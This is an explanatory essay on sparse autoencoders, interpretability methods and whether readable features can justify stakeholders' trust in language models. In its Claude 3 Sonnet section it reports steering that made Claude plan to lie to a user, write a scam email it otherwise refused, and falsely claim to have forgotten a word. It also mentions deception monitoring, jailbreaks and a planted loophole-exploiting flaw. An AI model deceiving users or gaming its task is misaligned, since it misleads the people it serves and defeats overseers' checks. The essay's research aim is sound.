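# Sparse autoencoders and stakeholder trust in language models

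## How sparse autoencoders work and what trust means here

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a language model as a short list of features, many of which a person can name. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) mentions a feature for Arabic text and another for citations in scientific papers. SAE research took off on very small models in 2023 and reached two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, in 2024 (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). Google DeepMind (2025) has since released Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and related tools for all its Gemma 3 models.

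Sparse autoencoders belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Some people hope that being able to read what goes on inside a model might give regulators, customers, doctors and the public a reason to trust it, and perhaps some common ground when they argue about its ethics. Some think readable features can justify that trust directly. Others expect features to help mainly expert auditors, whose word everyone else then takes. Some researchers would rather use other methods to read models, and critics would base trust on testing, on accountability, or on models simple enough to follow without special tools. Judging between these views requires knowing what a feature is and what it would mean for trust to be deserved.

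### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, set out the arithmetic for the transformer, the standard design of language models. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then works on each token's numbers separately. Both parts add their output to the list rather than overwriting it, so the list at any point is the sum of the token's starting numbers and all the outputs added so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into probabilities for the next token.

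An activation is the list of numbers that a model holds at one layer while it processes one token. This list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers can record activations from the residual stream or from inside an MLP. A neuron is one of the model's own units and supplies one number in an activation. In many MLPs, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

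### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Individual neurons in a model are often hard to interpret because the texts on which a neuron gives a high value may have nothing in common. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. They also cite an image model in which one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and a high value on one of them doesn't show which kind of input is present. Some later work presents neurons as a more useful unit of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found MLP neurons as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features,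 and the subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) calls many features of a related tool "Neurons in Disguise".

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. A direction is a fixed combination of neuron activations, such as a lot of neuron 3, a little of neuron 40 and a negative amount of neuron 97. A 500-dimensional space has room for only 500 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for a great many more that are nearly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that when one concept is present, concepts with overlapping directions appear slightly present too, an effect called interference. Interference does little harm if each concept is rare, because overlapping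 concepts will seldom occur together and a ReLU can cut off the small false readings.

Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each entry of their input vector x stood for one concept and was either zero, with a chosen probability, or a random number between 0 and 1. They trained the network to compress x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then reconstruct it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). In one case, x had five concepts of differing importance and h had two dimensions. When all five concepts were present most of the time, the network used one dimension for each of the two most important and dropped the rest. When the concepts were rare, it represented more than two of them, using directions that were not all perpendicular, so some concepts interfered with each other. A version without the final ReLU never represented more concepts than it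 had dimensions.

Large language models may not do the same, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemantic neurons are not enough to show that they do, because such neurons can arise in other ways. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three. In the simplest, concepts are exactly at right angles to one another but do not line up with the neurons.

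Bricken and colleagues use a single-neuron example to show that training can produce a neuron that responds to more than one thing, even without superposition. Suppose a text contains exactly one of four things, A, B, C or D, each equally often and each followed by its own next token, and suppose the neuron can only be on or off. If it turns on only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it turns on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it produces the neuron that responds to both. Bricken and colleagues accordingly stayed agnostic on whether models are in some deep sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. In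 *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) have since tied the hypothesis to older theory about sparse codes in brains, and they too list open problems.

### The autoencoder, step by step

An autoencoder is a network that learns to copy its input to its output through an intermediate form. The classic use is compression, where the intermediate form is shorter than the input. In an SAE it is longer, often many times so, but almost all of its values are zero. Peng and colleagues explain that a large body of text covers a huge number of concepts, while any one sentence contains only a few. An SAE should therefore have many features available but use only a few at a time.

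The language model itself stays frozen. The SAE takes one activation x at a time, and in the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a study from OpenAI, the encoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc).

It subtracts a baseline b_pre from the activation, takes a different weighted sum of the result for each feature, adds an offset, and sets anything negative to zero. The vector z then holds one strength per feature. The decoder rebuilds the activation from these strengths:

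x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength, adds up the results and restores the baseline. Training adjusts all these weights to lower the loss

||x − x̂||² + λ||z||₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation the SAE failed to rebuild. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the feature strengths. Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should find. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. They studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

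A two-dimensional example shows what the penalty does. Let the activation be x = (1.2, 1.6), and let the SAE have a baseline of zero and three features with directions d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8). Feature 1 at strength 1.2 and feature 2 at strength 1.6 rebuild x exactly, at a total strength of 2.8. Feature 3 alone also rebuilds x exactly, at strength 2.0, because 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Neither solution has any error, so their losses differ only in the penalty, which at λ = 0.1 is 0.28 for the pair and 0.20 for the single feature. If the model repeatedly produces activations along (0.6, 0.8), for example whenever it processes Korean text, an SAE with a separate feature for that direction will have a lower loss.

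The encoder has to keep features 1 and 2 off here, even though x has a component along each of them. It can do this because the weights that detect a feature can differ from the feature's direction. For example, weights of (1, −0.75) for feature 1 give 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 on this activation, but still give 1 on the activation (1, 0), where feature 1 should be on.

The penalty also makes the SAE understate the strength of a feature. If s is the strength of feature 3, the loss is (2 − s)² + 0.1s, because the feature's direction has length one. The slope is −2(2 − s) + 0.1, which is zero at s = 1.95. The loss there is 0.0025 + 0.195 = 0.1975, slightly lower than the 0.2 for a perfect copy. The SAE with the lowest loss therefore rebuilds x as (1.17, 1.56), with an error of (0.03, 0.04). Doubling λ doubles the shortfall in s. Shu and colleagues call this effect shrinkage bias, and several later designs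 exist largely to remove it.

The TopK design, which Gao and colleagues adapted from earlier work, drops the penalty. Its encoder keeps the k largest strengths, sets the others to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. In the example, if k = 1 and the encoder weights equal the three directions, the scores are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, so the encoder keeps feature 3 at its full 2.0 and the error disappears. In Gao and colleagues' tests, TopK also reconstructed activations more accurately than the ReLU design at the same sparsity, and the gap grew with scale. However, every token gets exactly k features, even when fewer would do. BatchTopK relaxes this by sharing one budget of features across a batch of tokens.

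Another variant, JumpReLU, gives each feature a threshold and keeps only scores above it, without reducing them. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used it for SAEs on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Gated SAEs separately determine whether a feature is active and estimate how strong it is.

In large SAEs, many features die, meaning that they stop activating entirely. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive, and in their own runs up to 90 per cent died without countermeasures. They then started the encoder as a mirror image of the decoder and added a loss term that keeps training dead features. With these changes, only 7 per cent of features died in a 16-million-feature SAE trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens.

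An SAE can score well on the loss without learning meaningful features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could give every possible direction its own feature and reconstruct every activation perfectly using one feature at a time. Those features would not help anyone understand the model.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes what an activation contains at one point and leaves out the computation that produced it. Transcoders address that gap. A transcoder takes the activation that enters an MLP and predicts the one that comes out, again by way of a few active features. Dunefsky and colleagues write it as

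z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec,

with the loss ||MLP(x) − TC(x)||² + λ||z||₁. Only the target differs from that of an SAE: the later activation takes the place of the one that went in. When the team judged 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, they could make sense of 41 from the transcoder and 38 from the SAE.

Transcoders make it easier to trace how one feature influences another. The effect of one SAE feature on a later one can pass through many MLP neurons, each with its own on-or-off behaviour, so it changes with every input. With transcoders, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one on the same token is the earlier feature's strength multiplied by the overlap between its decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction. The strength depends on the prompt, while the overlap is fixed by the weights. If the overlap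 is 0.5 and the earlier feature has strength 3, the contribution is 1.5. On a prompt where the earlier feature is inactive, the contribution is zero, but the overlap can still be read from the weights.

The same arithmetic can be extended through attention from one token to another. It also shows which vocabulary tokens directly activate a feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames and most Polish-looking.

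An attribution graph is a diagram showing which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. A researcher can build one by starting at an output and repeatedly finding the earlier features that contributed most. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) distinguishes per-layer transcoders, which each predict the output of one MLP, from cross-layer transcoders, which are trained jointly to predict contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs. Researchers have built attribution graphs with both kinds.

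### Labels, steering and probes

A trained SAE produces numbered features without labels. To label one, researchers run a large body of text through the language model and collect the passages where the feature is strongest. A person can read these passages and write a short label, but with thousands or millions of features, researchers usually have another language model do it. In the basic method that Peng and colleagues describe, researchers give this second model passages where the feature is strong and passages where it is weak, and it describes what the strong ones have in common. Researchers can also label a feature by looking at which next tokens its direction makes more likely.

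To score a label, a researcher has a language model mark fresh texts according to whether they fit the label, then measures how well those marks predict the feature's actual strength in each text. A label can miss text where the feature is active or cover text where it is inactive, and a loose scoring method may catch only one of these mistakes. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" covered every case where the feature was active (high recall) but also plenty of text where it was inactive (low precision), and an early automatic scoring method still gave it a high score. Scores also depend on the test passages. Almost any vague label is enough to distinguish a feature's strongest passages from random text, while a very narrow one may miss passages where the feature is moderately active. Peng and colleagues report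 no consensus on the best procedure, and researchers still dispute how well labels hold up under strict tests.

Even a label with a perfect score describes only when a feature is active, so finding out what the feature does requires an intervention. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example of one such intervention, called steering, using a feature labelled "cats". They encode an activation, increase the number for cats, decode the altered list, and replace the original activation with the result. The model's answer then drifts towards cats. Anthropic's best-known demonstration of steering produced a chatbot that brought the Golden Gate Bridge into its replies.

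Removing a feature is the same operation with its strength set to zero. If the output changes as expected from the feature's label, that is evidence that the model relied on the feature for that prompt. If nothing changes, either the feature did not matter there or something else compensated for its removal. Turning a feature up gives weaker evidence that the model relied on it, because a large increase along a direction can alter the output even if the model did not use that direction in its original answer. Any experiment that substitutes a rebuilt activation also introduces reconstruction error, so a careful comparison uses the unedited rebuilt activation as the baseline.

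To build a probe, a researcher picks a concept, gathers examples with and without it, and trains a simple classifier on the model's activations to tell the two apart. Peng and colleagues review work that includes a probe for whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A probe can only find a concept someone chose to look for, whereas an SAE produces candidate features that nobody specified. Gao and colleagues used probes to check SAEs. For each of 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising sentiment or language, they searched for the single SAE feature that best predicted the answer.

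### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in how a model behaves: the developers, the auditors and regulators who examine it, the organisations that deploy it, the professionals who use it and the people affected by its outputs. They face different risks. For example, a loan officer who uses a credit-scoring model risks losing money on a bad loan, while an applicant risks being refused a loan she deserved.

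*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) includes risk in its definition of trust. A person trusts a model if she believes it will keep to some contract and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. A contract here is any expectation, written or not, such as accurate answers, privacy or equal treatment across races. A person can trust a model to meet one of these expectations but not another, so the general question of whether people trust AI has no clear answer. If nothing is at stake, there is no trust to measure, which counts against experiments that ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task.

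Some philosophers argue that what people call trust in AI is only reliance, like relying on a chair. In their view, real trust depends on the other party's good will or sense of commitment, and a machine has neither. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) summarise this argument in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. They reply that people nevertheless treat AI systems as things they can trust, and that this has consequences whichever theory of trust is right.

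Trustworthiness is a property of the model, while trust is a person's attitude toward it, and either can exist without the other. Jacovi and Miller call a model trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is able to keep that contract. They call trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. If someone made the model worse at its task and the person's trust would not change, that trust is unwarranted, even when the model happens to be good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) adds that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. For example, someone who trusts an excellent model because she likes the company's logo trusts it about as much as she should, but only by luck.

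Jacovi and Miller describe two routes to warranted trust. Extrinsic trust comes from watching a model's behaviour, through test results, a record in use, or the opinion of an expert who has examined the model. It is only as good as the evaluation behind it. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing how the model reasons. The person must understand the model's true reasoning, and that reasoning must fit her prior idea of how such a decision should be made. A layman who cannot read an X-ray gains no intrinsic trust from a perfect account of how a model reads one. When SAE features are offered as a direct reason for trust, the trust sought is intrinsic, so the features must be faithful to the model's computation and the stakeholder must know enough to judge them.

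An explanation can also make a model more useful without making it more accurate. Jacovi and Miller imagine a classifier that is right only half the time but whose errors follow a pattern. Once an explanation reveals the pattern, a user can tell which of the classifier's answers to accept.

That ability is close to what researchers call appropriate reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Experimenters can observe reliance directly because it is behaviour, but they usually measure trust with a questionnaire. People's reported trust often doesn't match their reliance. Everett and colleagues cite people who say they trust a system but do not use it, and others who call AI untrustworthy but still change their judgements on its advice.

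Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found little agreement on how to measure it. Ten used what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, based only on the advice and the final decision, in which accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. The weakness of this view is that it also counts people as relying appropriately when they would have given the right answer anyway. Ten others recorded each person's own answer before showing the advice. When the two differed, these experiments measured how often people switched from a wrong answer to correct advice and how often they kept a right answer despite wrong advice. The remaining two measured how far the technology dominates the user, whether the effect is good or bad. In 20 of the 22 studies the participants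 were novices, which limits how far the results apply to doctors or auditors.

Trust can rise while trustworthiness stays the same. In a made-up example, a hospital uses a language model to read referral letters and advise whether each patient is urgent. On 100 letters, the advice is right 80 times. The doctors rate their trust in it at 5 out of 10. They accept 72 of the 80 right recommendations and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, so they make 84 correct decisions. The supplier then adds a panel that lists the active features beside each recommendation, with labels such as "chest pain" and "rapid weight loss". The model does not change and is still right on 80 letters. The labels look sensible, and the doctors' trust rating rises to 8. They now accept 76 of the right recommendations but also 16 of the wrong ones, and their correct decisions fall to 80.

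Jacovi and Miller mention a similar real case, in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy. To find the cause of such a rise, they propose measuring the doctors' trust, secretly replacing the model with a worse one while the interface still looks just as sensible, and measuring trust again. If the doctors' trust stays the same, it came from the interface.

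## The case that readable features can earn stakeholders' trust

The doctors in the hypothetical hospital could not tell whether the labels on their panel matched anything inside the model. People who hope to use features to build trust think this can change. If the labels are accurate, and someone has used them to find and fix the model's faults, a doctor who sees them has a new reason to trust the model.

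Trust has been a concern in SAE research from early on. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) was motivated by the worry that "AI systems that we cannot trust are being widely deployed". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that powerful AI systems will be so central to the economy and national security that it is "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue that AI systems must be interpretable if people are to audit, trust and control them. They write that without interpretability, alignment (the effort to make AI act as people intend) "becomes a matter of hope".

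### The argument in five steps

Put together from these and similar works, the argument runs as follows.

1. Opacity blocks checking. Nobody can look at a language model's numbers and see why it gave an answer, and tests of its answers miss faults that appear only in situations nobody tried. (Empirical.)
2. SAEs make the internals readable. They turn activations into features that people can name, and the names are right. (Empirical.)
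3. People can check and correct what they can read. An investigator can find faults in the features that she would otherwise have missed, and can use the features to repair them. (Empirical.)
4. A system that has passed such checks deserves trust. (Partly a judgement about how safe is safe enough, and partly an empirical question about how many faults the checks miss.)
5. Stakeholders who see the checks will trust the system. (Empirical, but about people and not about models.)

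Amodei gives the best reasons for the claim about opacity. Ordinary software does what a programmer wrote it to do, but a language model's abilities emerge from training, and its developers can't list them in advance. They can question the model, but its answers are poor evidence of whether it is deceitful. They can block known jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards), but they discover new ones only when somebody tries them. Someone who could read the model's internals might find deceit or weaknesses directly.

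The last step matters because a good system goes unused if stakeholders ignore sound checks. The kind of trust also depends on who reads the features. A doctor who reads them herself could gain intrinsic trust, while her patient, who only hears that somebody has read them, would have extrinsic trust.

### Two studies of small models

In 2023, the evidence that SAEs could make a model readable came from models far smaller than those in commercial use. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly with two open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. An activation in the smaller model has 512 numbers, and the SAEs in their main comparison had 1,024 features, twice that many.

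GPT-4 labeled each feature. GPT-3.5 then used the label to predict the feature's strength in ten more passages, five strong examples and five chosen at random. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. The results were uneven. Among the first few features in one layer, one for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one labeled "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly worse than having no label.

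On average, though, SAE features scored far higher than single numbers in the activation, random directions, or directions from two older statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The advantage was largest in the early layers. By layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the last layer the SAE was hardly better than the alternatives.

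Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the features helped produce the model's output. They gave Pythia-410M sentences in which, for example, Alice and Bob go to the store and Alice gives a snack to someone the model has to name. They ran the model on one sentence and on a version with a different name, then copied feature strengths from the second run into the first, a few at a time. Turning the first answer into the second took fewer changes with SAE features than with principal components. In a separate case, removing a feature for apostrophes mainly made "s" less likely as the next token, as the feature's label would suggest.

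The SAE's reconstructions were far from complete. When the team substituted them for the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 25 equals the uncertainty of an even choice among 25 tokens. The team also varied the sparsity penalty and plotted the average number of active features against the variance left unexplained. The curve had no bend to suggest a natural place to set the penalty, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide activations into features. If so, two auditors could examine the same model and list different features.

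Cunningham and colleagues hoped that their work would be a step towards "enumerative safety", which they called an ambitious dream. The idea is to list every feature in a model, explain the model's computations in terms of those features, and so guarantee that it will not do anything dangerous.

A month later, Bricken and colleagues published their study of a one-layer model. They argued that the typical feature was interpretable and that the features together explained a non-trivial part of what the layer did. They also said that for a decomposition to be useful, people must be able to describe when each feature is active, changing a feature must have effects that fit the description, and the features must account for a significant portion of what the layer does.

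With a network decomposed into readable features, an investigator could watch for a particular feature, change the network's behaviour predictably, or show that it had used a given property of the input on a given occasion. An applicant who suspects that a credit model refused her because of her postcode would want that last kind of evidence. But Bricken and colleagues had trouble telling how close they were to such a decomposition. They looked for a single number that would show whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) was working, as test error does for an ordinary model, and found nothing satisfactory.

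### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would work on a model that people used. They chose Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, and trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from halfway through it. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active in each SAE, which for the largest is fewer than one in 100,000.

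Each SAE explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, where the share explained is

1 − Σ||x − x̂||² / Σ||x − x̄||²

and x̄ is the average activation. At 65 per cent, the squared errors add up to 35 per cent of what they would be if the SAE always guessed the average. The share of dead features was about 2 per cent in the smallest SAE, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest.

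The best-known of these features responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on descriptions of the bridge in English, Chinese, Russian, Greek and several other languages, and on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE had trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations on a scale from 0 to 3 for how well the text fitted the label. Text that activated the feature strongly fitted the label very well, while weaker activations included some on similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

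Templeton and colleagues then held the feature at ten times its highest observed value, a form of steering they call clamping, and Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The chatbot Anthropic made this way became known as Golden Gate Claude. The experiment was a real test of the label, because the researchers had chosen the label by looking at where the feature was active and then intervened in conversations where it was not, so the effect might not have matched. The experiment doesn't show how much the model relies on the feature in normal use, when the feature's value never gets near the clamped level.

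A feature for errors in computer code was active on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, on division by zero and on several other kinds of bug, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the team turned the feature up on correct code, Claude produced an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, Claude gave the output the code would have produced without the fault.

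Templeton and colleagues also looked for features connected with harm, and changed the model's behaviour with many of them:

- With a feature for unsafe code at five times its maximum, Claude wrote a program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, a classic security flaw.
- A feature for gender bias in professions made Claude complete a sentence about a nurse with "she" and explain that most nurses have historically been women. Without steering, it had offered both "he" and "she".
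- A feature for secrecy led Claude to write out a plan to lie to the user.
- A feature for scam emails led it to write one, which it otherwise refused to do.

One case from Templeton and colleagues illustrates most of the argument for trust. They asked Claude to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although the word was still in the text it was processing. Among the features active just before the reply, they noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they set that feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude gave the word and explained that it could not forget. A feature for openness and honesty had a similar effect. They found the dilemma feature without looking for it, which they count as an advantage over probes. But they already knew that the reply was false, so the case is better evidence that adjusting features can correct a falsehood than that examining them can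 reveal an unknown one.

Templeton and colleagues also found that the most active features may not be the ones that most affect the model's answer, so showing users a list of active features could mislead them. In one example, Claude correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball with "Sacramento". When the team removed features one at a time, the five with the largest effect were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which is a sensible route to the answer. But the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt and the California feature the 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. A quicker calculation that estimates each feature's effect identified eight of those ten. The team describes the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and on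 some other prompts they found no such interesting intermediate steps.

Their conclusions were cautious. A feature for lying shows only that a model represents the concept, as any model trained on stories of betrayal will. They had good evidence that when a feature is strongly active its concept is present, but they found it hard to measure how reliably a feature becomes active when its concept is present. Monitoring for deception requires that second measurement, because a lie that doesn't activate the feature would look like an honest answer. They also lacked rigorous methods for judging whether features capture the model's computations, and wrote that the work did not show "that any features are *actually* useful for safety".

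*Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet*, a blog post from the United Nations University, presented the findings as a significant step towards trustworthy AI that is in line with ethical standards. However, people who agree on what a feature means may still disagree about those standards.

### Sixteen million features for GPT-4

In June 2024, a few weeks after the Claude study, Gao and colleagues reported an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4. Two competing companies had therefore found recognisable features in their own commercial models. Gao and colleagues also found that larger SAEs generally did better on their measures of feature quality. In the much smaller GPT-2, removing one feature tended to affect a small part of the model's predictions, about 10 to 14 per cent by their measure, compared with 60 per cent for removing a single number from the activation.

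They also showed that an SAE's apparent quality depends heavily on the measure used. A common test replaces a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and compares the increase in loss with the increase from setting the activations to zero. The GPT-4 SAE scored 98.2 per cent on this test. But zeroing the activations damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally and 12.0 with its activations at zero. A score of 98.2 per cent then means a loss of 2.18, and training a model to a loss of 2.0 might cost many times more than training one to 2.18.

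Gao and colleagues therefore preferred to measure how much computing power it would take to train a model with the same loss. With the SAE's reconstructed activations in place, GPT-4 did only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-4. A regulator who heard only the earlier figure would think that the SAE had captured nearly everything.

Two of their other findings suggest that SAEs do not yet make large models readable. Larger language models needed larger SAEs to reach the same error. When the team randomly sampled feature activations, a large fraction, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic", meaning they did not fit a single concept.

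### What a doctor would see

In *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Mount Sinai health system in New York, make a case for SAEs in medicine. They argue that doctors will not fully adopt language models whose decisions they can't inspect. Doctors are a promising audience for features because they are trained in how to make a diagnosis and could compare the model's reasons with their own.

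Metzger and colleagues propose showing doctors the most important features at several stages of the model's processing, as a flowchart or a short written explanation. The display would show where the information came from and how uncertain it was, and it could appear in the patient's electronic record. For a patient with worsening heart failure, the features might be "interstitial edema" (fluid in the tissue), "cardiomegaly on chest x-ray" (an enlarged heart), "congestive heart failure" and "Xarelto" (a drug that prevents blood clots). Metzger and colleagues point out that these features raise suspicion of the diagnosis without confirming it. The output would be more meaningful if it also included features for a raised level of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, and for an ultrasound showing that the heart pumps weakly.

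They also want the display to expose mistakes. If a model recommends an unsafe drug, an analysis might show that it ignored an allergy in the notes, learned a false association in training, or used the patient's race, gender or social position.

In practice, it would be difficult to tell from an SAE's features that the model had ignored an allergy. If no allergy feature appears, the model may have lost the information, but the SAE may also lack a feature for that allergy or have failed to reconstruct the part of the activation that contains the information. Even if the feature appears, later layers may not have used it. A doctor could learn more by deleting the allergy from the notes and checking whether the recommendation changes, which doesn't require an SAE. The SAE could then help find where the model lost the information.

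Doctors would also have to write or check the labels. Metzger and colleagues describe a feature that is active on "chest pain", "ST segment" (part of a heart trace) and "troponin" (a sign of damage to heart muscle). One doctor might label it "myocardial infarction", a heart attack, and another "unstable angina", a different diagnosis. Metzger and colleagues suggest that hospitals share the labelling, keep every doctor's label instead of taking a majority vote, and show users where the labellers disagreed. Cost is another reason to share, because training one SAE costs an estimated $1,000 to $4,000 in computing and each layer of interest needs its own.

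The doctor is therefore meant to trust a particular recommendation because the labelled features fit the patient and the diagnosis. But Metzger and colleagues call SAEs "post hoc auditing tools rather than clinical validation tools", and add that features can't establish that a recommendation is correct or safe. Their article is a viewpoint without new data. They support the claim that doctors will respond with more trust by analogy with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. They credit Grad-CAM with increasing both trust and performance in radiology. Experiments with users test the claim about trust more directly.

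They also suggest letting doctors turn features up or down so that a model follows a treatment guideline or their own preferences. Having some control over the model would give doctors a second reason to trust it. But the Claude experiments show only that large changes to a feature can redirect a model's output. A hospital would need evidence that small changes improve some recommendations without making others worse.

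### Evidence for auditors, insurers and buyers

Sengupta and colleagues expect private bodies to do much of the governing of AI, through audits, certificates, insurance and the terms on which customers buy models. All of these need evidence that others can reproduce, and *Interpretability as Alignment* argues that mechanistic interpretability can supply it. The proposal includes several methods besides SAEs, some of which trace circuits, groups of connected parts of a model that together perform a task.

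Each institution would use the evidence differently. An auditor would read a permanent log that links the model's outputs to the circuits behind them, and could check whether circuits for detecting bias activate as they should across demographic groups. A certifier would repeat a standard set of interventions on each new version of a model to confirm that its circuits still behave the same way. An insurer would base its price partly on how robust the safety-critical circuits are, and a buyer could require traceable decisions in the contract. They would trust that the model reaches its decisions in an acceptable way, which good behaviour in tests can't guarantee. The public would benefit mainly through the certificate or the insurance.

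Sengupta and colleagues want developers to build models for this purpose from the start, with separate modules, sparse activity and fewer polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues had already trained models with very sparse activity, in some cases with only one neuron active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They concluded that changes to a language model's design could not make it fully readable, and turned to SAEs instead. A developer who followed the proposal would have to solve a problem that Bricken and colleagues had abandoned.

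The proposal includes no experiments, and the evidence it cites on SAEs is mixed. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that training an SAE again can give different features, which is a problem for a certifier who needs repeatable results. They also cite a benchmark on which other ways of locating circuits often beat SAE features. Their main fear is "explanation theater", in which a story about a model is convincing but does not survive scrutiny. An audit based on such a story could leave everyone more confident in an unsafe model than no audit would. They recommend starting with trial audits of medium-sized open models, and say that the tools, training and institutions for routine use do not yet exist at scale.

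### A scan before release

Amodei makes the most ambitious version of the trust argument in his essay. He wants developers to be able to give a model something like an MRI scan, with a high chance of finding tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses to jailbreaks and many other problems. They would scan the model, train it further to fix the problem, and scan it again. In April 2025 he wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His own forecast was slower. He would bet strongly on a reliable scan for very advanced models within five to ten years, but worried that such models might arrive first.

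Developers would be the first to rely on the scan when deciding whether a model is fit for release. Amodei also considers customers, writing that companies avoid AI in some financial and safety-critical work because nobody can set firm limits on its errors, and that in mortgage lending the law is an obstacle because lenders must be able to explain their decisions. A scan would help more with the first problem than the second. It could show that a model has no general tendency to discriminate, but the lender must still give a refused applicant the reasons for her own refusal.

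Amodei supports his optimism with the SAE results and later work on circuits. When a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, one circuit links "Dallas" to "Texas" and then to "Austin". His most direct evidence that interpretability helps find faults is an exercise at Anthropic. One team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was a flaw to find. Before a release, people would also need good reason to trust a scan that found nothing.

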